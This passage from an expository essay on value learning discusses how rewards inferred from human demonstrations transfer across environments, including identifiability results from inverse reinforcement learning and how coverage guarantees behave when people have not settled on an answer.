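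Adapting to a new setting can require a lot of data even under favourable assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that a small class contains a perfect rule for the new setting and that the two settings are closely related. The number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled.

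### Watching people in two environments

Sometimes the reward stays the same and only the consequences of actions change. Suppose a person always presses the left of two buttons, and it opens the door to a garden. She may want to reach the garden, or she may just like pressing the left button. Both candidate rewards favor the left button until an agent enters a building where the right button opens the garden door. Watching someone with the same reward in that building would show which candidate is correct.

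*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves more general results of this kind. Earlier work had shown that two experts with the same reward are enough if the learner knows exactly how each of them behaves and their environments differ in a way that satisfies a rank condition. The paper shows that the rank condition isn't enough when the learner has only demonstrations, because it requires the environments to differ in certain directions but not by any minimum amount. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the experts' behaviour can cause large errors in the reward.

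Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any new dynamics, while a reward learned from one expert transfers only to small changes in the dynamics. They also provide an algorithm with a guarantee for a limited number of demonstrations. The results suggest that designers should collect evidence from deliberately varied environments, much as varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the experts share one reward that already applies to everything the agent will encounter.

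### When people haven't settled the answer

Coverage means that a set contains the right answer, so it requires a right answer to exist. Splintering can leave people without a settled one. For example, once surgeons could restart a stopped heart, people had to decide whether to keep the old definition of death. Until they decided, it was arguably unclear what a set with 90% coverage was supposed to contain.

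Designers can restore a definite answer by asking people and counting each person's judgement as correct for that person. Suppose 60% of people would give a new plan a score of 5 and 40% would give it −5. With enough answers for calibration, a 90% interval from −5 to 5 covers the next person's score. The agent can use this interval to see how much people disagree, but not to decide whose judgement to follow. If people discuss the plan and all settle on −8, their score falls outside the interval. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct this error, because the plan hasn't changed.

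There may also be several acceptable extensions, and coverage could then mean either that the set contains at least one of them or that it contains them all. Suppose people would accept either the well-being reward or a "choice" reward, which gives the drug 8 because customers want it and is the same as the well-being reward for every other plan. A set with the click, smile and choice rewards contains one acceptable extension, and the worst-case rule selects the drug, which scores at least 7 under all three. If people later adopt the well-being reward, the drug is worth −8.

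If the set contains clicks, smiles and both acceptable extensions, the rule picks good service. Good service is worth 6 under either extension or any blend of the two, so the guarantee holds even before people decide between them.
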